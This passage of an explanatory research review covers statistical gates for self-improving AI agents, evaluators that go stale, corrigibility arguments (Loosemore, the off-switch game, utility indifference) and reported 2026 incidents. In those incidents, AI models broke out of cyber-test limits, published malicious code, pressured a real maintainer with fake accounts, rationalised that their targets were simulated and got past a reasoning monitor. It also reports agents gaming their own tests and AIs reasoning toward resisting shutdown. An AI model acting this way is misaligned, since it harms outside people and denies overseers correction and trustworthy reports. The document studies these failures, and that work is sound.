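TRUST also uses betting, but it tests whether a candidate is at least 10 points worse than the current agent. For each task, it converts the difference between the two scores into a number Y. Y is 1 if only the candidate succeeds, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if only the current agent succeeds, with values in between for partial success. A candidate that is 10 points worse has an average Y of 0.45. After each task, the gate multiplies its money by

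1 + η(Y − u)/u,

where η is the fraction it bets and u is 0.45 if the task is new.

If the gate bets half its money, a win multiplies the money by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5. A tie helps the candidate slightly, because a version that nearly always ties is unlikely to be 10 points worse. TRUST runs four betting strategies at once, with η set to 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and averages the results.

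Each round draws up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200, so the agent soon sees many tasks again and may have adapted to them. TRUST therefore raises u in proportion to the chance that the next task is a repeat, up to 0.46 when a repeat is certain, which means the candidate needs better results to pass.

The gate accepts the candidate if its money reaches 1/α, and a budget rule sets α. Over 30 rounds, TRUST by default spends one thirtieth of its 30% budget in each round, which is 1 percentage point. It then sets

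α = amount spent × (number of updates accepted so far + 1).

In the first round, α is 1% and the money must reach 100 dollars. Once the gate has accepted two updates, α is 3% for the same spending, and about 33 dollars is enough.

The gate can become less strict in this way because one harmful update is a smaller share of a longer list of accepted updates. If the gate has already accepted R updates, accepting a harmful one adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final harmful share. The chance of accepting it is at most α, so on average it adds no more than α/(R + 1), which is the amount counted toward the 30% limit in that round. These amounts never total more than 30%, so the expected share of harmful updates doesn't either.

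Before each test, a language model reads about the candidate update and can raise or lower the amount of risk allowed for it. If the model judges badly, the agent may miss improvements, but the 30% limit still holds because the model can't increase the total risk allowed.

### What TRUST achieved

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, on three sets of tasks. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, DROP has questions that combine reading with steps such as arithmetic, and APPS has programming problems. The agents revised their reasoning rules, memory, choice of information and working procedure for 30 rounds, with five runs for each combination of model and task set. The table shows averages over the six combinations.

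| Gate | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Real improvements it accepted | Final gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.59% | 51% | 23.64 |
| PACE | 1.11% | 8% | 22.40 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, less strict version | 0% | 0.6% | 2.77 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, stricter version | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 24.84 |

TRUST accepted about one in seven of the real improvements, but it kept almost everything it gained. Its largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for the simple rule. Its lead of 1.2 points in final gain is small relative to the variation between runs, and the simple rule finished higher in two of the six combinations. The evidence that TRUST accepts fewer useless updates is much stronger than the evidence that it produces a larger final gain.

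The researchers had planted weaknesses in the starting agents, so large improvements were available early on. When only small improvements are left, they would probably be harder to get past the gate.

The guarantee is also much weaker than the measured result. The 2.78% includes every accepted update that failed to help, while the theorem only guarantees that the expected share of accepted updates that lose 10 points or more is at most 30%. An agent could lose nine points at every update without exceeding this limit. Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep, and it can occur whenever a new version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last.

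A strict gate can also slow learning. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthetic experiment with a simple pushing task. A gate with a very cautious test accepted none of the candidate updates, and one with a more sensitive test accepted 31.6% of the same candidates. In separate runs, a learner that adopted every update did better than a learner with either gate. Adopting every update is more likely to work better than gating when most updates are good and the learner can recover from the bad ones.

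### Harms the test doesn't measure

All these limits concern the true average score on tasks like those in the test. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with HyperAgents in which the training tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates. The system added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. A gate that checked only whether the code worked could have kept its total risk of error within the limit and still accepted the instruction.

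A test can also be very accurate overall but wrong about the changes an agent proposes. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) proves this with an example. Suppose a test scores 1,000 versions of an agent correctly, except that it swaps two neighbouring scores. Its average error is about two millionths on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent only proposes replacing the better of those two versions with the worse one, the test approves a harmful change every time.

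Reusing tasks makes errors more likely. In one of the six combinations, Gao and colleagues varied the size of TRUST's correction for reuse. Without a correction, 23.33% of accepted updates were not improvements. The share was 10% with the usual correction and zero with a correction three times as large. Gao and colleagues don't yet have a way to calculate the right size from the data. If the correction is too small, the 30% guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too large, the gate rejects more good updates.

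A gate can also contain an ordinary bug. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) reports that a five-character mistake in an acceptance test's code put a function's arguments in the wrong order. As a result, the old and new versions tied on every proposal, and every proposal passed for a full batch of runs. The main evaluation used different code, so its scores did not reveal the failure.

### Evaluators that go stale

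An evaluator that works well at first may become unreliable as the agent improves. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to grasp objects. Early on it mostly misses, so a sensor that detects whether the object has left the table is a useful test. Later the robot may lift the object every time but squeeze it hard enough to damage it, and these grasps will still pass the test.

An evaluator can also fail when an agent uses it on new tasks. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote control programs for robots and saved useful code for later tasks. In one simulated run, an agent saved a program for checking whether an attempt had succeeded. This checker passed 699 later attempts, 91% of which had actually failed. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

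More attempts would not have revealed the problem, because the checker would have passed most of the new failures too. Even a carefully calibrated checker can miss failures. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of evaluators for robots, points out that a statistical limit on a checker's errors may not hold when new tasks differ from those used for calibration.

Agents often overrate their work when they write their own tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examined 35 combinations of a model and a video game. In every case the agent's final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random moves. Some agents had found a good strategy and then edited it out, while their tests changed to match the new mistakes.

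In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents wrote checks to detect when their programs stopped working. After unannounced changes to the game Seaquest, these checks missed 63% of 201 failures. A simple rule based on the program's success count missed only 7%. Such a rule is useful only where the program can observe its own success, which is not always possible.

One remedy is to regularly check the evaluator against a fixed standard. *VeriFine* (2026) uses an AI judge to train a model and also tests the model on a fixed evaluation based on human annotations. If the judge's scores keep rising but the fixed evaluation's results don't, the system collects human feedback on the model's recent outputs and updates the judge.

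Updating the evaluator also affects the error budget. The Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee assumes that the measure of success stays the same, so an update that improved the agent by the old measure may be harmful by the new one. Someone has to show that the new evaluator's tests are valid before the agent can use it, and the evaluator's own scores can't show this.

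## Whether an AI that knows it can err will accept correction

When a harmful change gets past every test, people can still stop the agent and repair it, as long as the agent lets them. Even an agent that knows it makes mistakes may refuse. It may doubt its methods without doubting its aims, and what it knows about its mistakes may have little effect on what it does.

### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked a familiar cautionary tale about AI. Programmers tell a superintelligent AI to make humans happy, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, whether they like it or not. Loosemore argued that an AI clever enough to be unstoppable would not do this:

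1. A highly intelligent AI will know that its reasoning can go wrong.
2. Its makers tell it that the dopamine plan is an example, because a design error has led it to a conclusion that they never intended.
3. If it carries on, it is treating its own conclusion as beyond question.
4. This contradicts what it knows about itself, and no coherent intelligence could tolerate the contradiction.

Loosemore called the attitude in step 3 the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An AI with this attitude can be uncertain about many things and attach a probability to each conclusion. But once it has reached a conclusion, it never considers that its reasoning may have led to an absurd result.

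Step 1 is hard to dispute. An AI has limited time and evidence, and Loosemore points out that it will also know that its more abstract concepts have blurred edges and that updates to its own reasoning methods may have unexpected effects.

Loosemore expected such an AI to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it. Its decisions would then emerge from a great many weak constraints, so that no single goal statement could override all the others. It would also protect the code that compares its plans with its makers' stated intentions. If he is right, the ability to modify itself would make a badly designed AI safer.

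### Doubting a plan and doubting a goal

Critics replied that step 3 treats two kinds of doubt as one. An AI may doubt that the drip will make people happy, and it should listen to anyone with evidence about that. But it may have no doubt that it should make people happy, because this is its goal rather than something it has concluded. When its makers protest, it learns that they regret giving it this goal, but the goal gives it no reason to care about their regret.

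A chess program is in a similar position if its owner wants it to let a child win. It may be unsure which move is best, but it is only unsure about how to win. Telling it what the owner wants would not change its moves unless someone had programmed it to take the owner's wishes into account.

Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about people. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because that led to reproduction, but people who learn this don't decide that contraception is wrong. They understand the process that shaped them and feel no need to adopt its "purpose."

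Loosemore's argument works better if the AI's goal refers to what its makers want, because their protest is then evidence that the plan fails by the AI's own standard. But someone still has to write that goal correctly. Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's warning that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore objects that an AI that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting should ask them before rewiring them. This objection is fair for an AI with a rule to ask first, but an AI whose only goal is its programmers' satisfaction has no such rule.

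In later discussion, Loosemore answered that he meant the doctrine to describe an AI that sees overwhelming evidence that its plan conflicts with the point of its goal, but goes ahead because its programming compels it to. He had never meant an AI that was unaware of the problem. He accepted that certain planning mechanisms would behave like this, but thought they would produce absurd plans throughout the AI's development, so it would never learn enough about the world to outwit anyone. He also thought it artificial to separate final goals, which an AI pursues for their own sake, from intermediate goals, which it can revise.

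This turns a claim about logic into a prediction about engineering. The prediction is plausible for an AI that misreads every instruction, but less convincing for one whose goal matches its makers' intentions in every situation it meets during development and departs from them only later. Making every goal revisable doesn't settle the matter either, because the AI needs a standard for revising its goals, and a faulty standard can preserve itself just as a faulty goal can.

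### The off-switch game

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the off-switch game, in which an AI's goal is to do what a person values, but the AI is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the person by proposing the action and letting them either allow it or switch the AI off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because they will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The AI therefore has a reason of its own to leave the off switch working.

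People also make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the AI would be wrong to act. If the possible gain and loss are equal, the AI does better by deferring only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is, whatever the probability that the action is good. The table shows what happens as the AI becomes more confident.

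| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

In the last row, the AI still knows it can err, but it has concluded that it errs less often than the person does, so it expects to do better by ignoring the switch.

### When the AI has nothing left to learn

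Yudkowsky calls a more general version of this the problem of fully updated deference. The AI gains from deferring because it learns about the person's values from their verdict. If it has observed people for so long that it can predict every verdict and the reasons behind it, it learns nothing new by deferring. When it expects the person to object for a good reason, it can drop the plan without being told. When it expects a mistaken objection, it will want to go ahead anyway. It may still be unsure what people value, but it will act on its best guess because hearing the objection would not reduce that uncertainty.

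An AI that has learned the wrong lesson about people's values may be just as confident as one that has really learned everything they can teach it. One could argue that resisting correction is harmless if the AI has learned those values well, since it would serve people better by overruling their mistakes, but the AI that has learned the wrong lesson is the one people most need to switch off.

A wrong model of human values can remove an AI's incentive to defer well before it has learned all it can. Suppose an AI that controls a dam considers only two possibilities: that people care most about electricity, or that they care most about water for farms. It can't represent that they also care about a village downstream. When it is about to open the gates and flood the village, its operators try to stop it. Neither possibility explains their objection, so the AI attributes it to human error. It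 may calculate that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, as in the last row of the table, when acting is really worth −10. Each further objection that it can't explain will lead it to judge the operators less reliable. Ryan Carey has constructed formal examples in which a programming error of this general kind leaves an AI with no incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Soares and Fallenstein had made a similar criticism in 2014. An AI that is uncertain about moral questions can learn values from people, but it does so within a framework its designers chose. If the framework is flawed, the AI still has an incentive to resist changes to it.

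### Building an AI that expects to be flawed

Soares and Fallenstein therefore want an AI to reason as if it were incomplete and possibly flawed in dangerous ways, including ways it can't describe. They call this *corrigible reasoning*. An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it. They reject the idea of simply penalising deception and manipulation, because the AI would still have a reason to resist correction and might find a way that the definitions of those terms didn't cover.

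In one small test problem, an AI has a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should not try to prevent or cause the press. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 to the AI, shutting down is worth 0, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press the button. The AI's expected value is 7, and it can raise that to 10 by disabling the button. If shutting down were worth 12, it would try to get someone to press the button.

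Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, here means giving the AI exactly 10 in either case. The AI then has no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to preserve it. If leaving the button out of a successor's code made the successor slightly faster, the AI would leave it out. Soares and Fallenstein call the proposal a partial solution.

Another proposal is that an AI should judge its own confident conclusions as an outsider would. Suppose an AI that manages a company's accounts is 95% sure that it should lock out its supervisor for the company's own good. An outsider would ask how often systems like this one are right when they reach such a conclusion. If they had been wrong 150 times out of 200, the outsider would put the probability that the AI is right at 25%. By the sums in the off-switch game, acting is then worth −5, while deferring to a supervisor who errs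 5% of the time is worth 2. The AI can therefore conclude that deferring is better without finding any flaw in its argument for the lockout. This reasoning resembles Roush's rule for correcting one's confidence.

The main criticism is that an AI can't think "my reasoning might not be right" without some standard of what would be right. It can then average over its remaining uncertainty and choose the action that does best by that standard. Its record of past mistakes is more evidence, and once the AI has taken it into account, it has no further reason to hold back. On this view, people stay humble partly because they judge themselves by several inconsistent standards and never work out the consequences, a habit that may not be worth copying in a machine.

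Defenders of the proposal accept that an ideal reasoner wouldn't need it, but they think an imperfect one may do better if it explicitly asks how often it goes wrong in similar situations. The answer depends on which situations count as similar. An AI that wanted to go ahead could choose to compare itself only with systems that had checked their work as carefully as it believed it had. It might also be the first system of its ability, with no record to consult.

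### Models that explained away the evidence

These arguments mostly depend on an AI acting on what it knows. Several incidents in 2026 cast doubt on whether it will. In a September assessment, Anthropic examined cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional company. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

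In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. Throughout the run, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

The model could have recognized that it was dealing with real systems. Anthropic took the outputs that the model had received during the run and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real only three times, or about 1% of the time.

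Anthropic also paused a copy of the run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, that figure had fallen close to zero, although the evidence that the internet was real had become stronger. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2%, calling the first figure a "lazy hedge".

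Two other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays where Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. When it realised its mistake, it stopped at once, as Loosemore would have hoped. This may have been luck, because in most replays the model carried on.

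### What the models said and what they did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July. Mythos 5 again had to retrieve data from a simulated network, this time with internet access that AISI had deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who runs it. AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm.

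Anthropic replayed that run from a point just before the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would stop if it knew more. During a long task, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another AI simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the situation.

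With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But its behaviour didn't change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every replay. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently continued in situations where, when asked separately, they answered that continuing would harm real people.

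So a model can give the right answer about an action and still take it. This is a problem for step 4 of Loosemore's argument, which assumes that an AI will be forced to change course when its actions contradict what it knows. His critics expected an AI to understand the objection and not care, which isn't quite what happened either. These models mostly found reasons to believe that there was nobody to harm.

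Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad reason that the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 mentioned that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though such files are common in real projects. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer couldn't be an outsider because a responsible test would never involve attacking one. In doing so, it assumed that the attack was part of the test. All the bad reasons favoured carrying on. If the model had merely been careless, some of its mistakes should have favoured stopping.

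It is less clear that the models "knew" about the harm while they were attacking. A direct question makes a model consider harm, which it might otherwise never do. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The gap between words and actions also depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, they found a clear gap in only three models. But an agent that considers harm only when asked will not correct itself while working alone.

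### Facts and instructions

Mythos 5 did respond to some interventions. The table shows what it did in replays of the two incidents.

| What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the internet was real | Acted outside its test environment about as often as before | Anthropic |
| 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real outsider | Continued the attack every time | Järviniemi and colleagues |
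| The same clarifications and an explicit order not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 replays | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| A flat statement that it had reached the real internet | Abandoned its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays | Anthropic |
| A reminder to stay within the task, just before its next action | Stopped in 90% of replays | Anthropic |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays | Anthropic |

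Evidence that the model was making a mistake had little effect unless it was conclusive, while a direct instruction usually worked. This suggests that such a model is fairly likely to accept correction from people but unlikely to correct itself when the evidence leaves room for doubt. Anthropic also found no sign that the models in its four incidents tried to hide what they were doing. But an instruction loses half its effect after three of the model's own turns, so it is a weak safeguard in a run as long as the Mythos 5 run, which lasted nearly 1,900 actions.

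The cause is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish their tasks, but they had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic, which had access, found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on. This counts against the idea that training directly encouraged such reasoning.

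Later models attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models suspected far more often that their behaviour was being tested, so they may have been better at recognising the test rather than more careful. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it said, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated.

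People can correct an agent during a task only if they notice that something is wrong, and the model's reasoning also made that harder. Anthropic tested an automatic monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for reckless behaviour. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.
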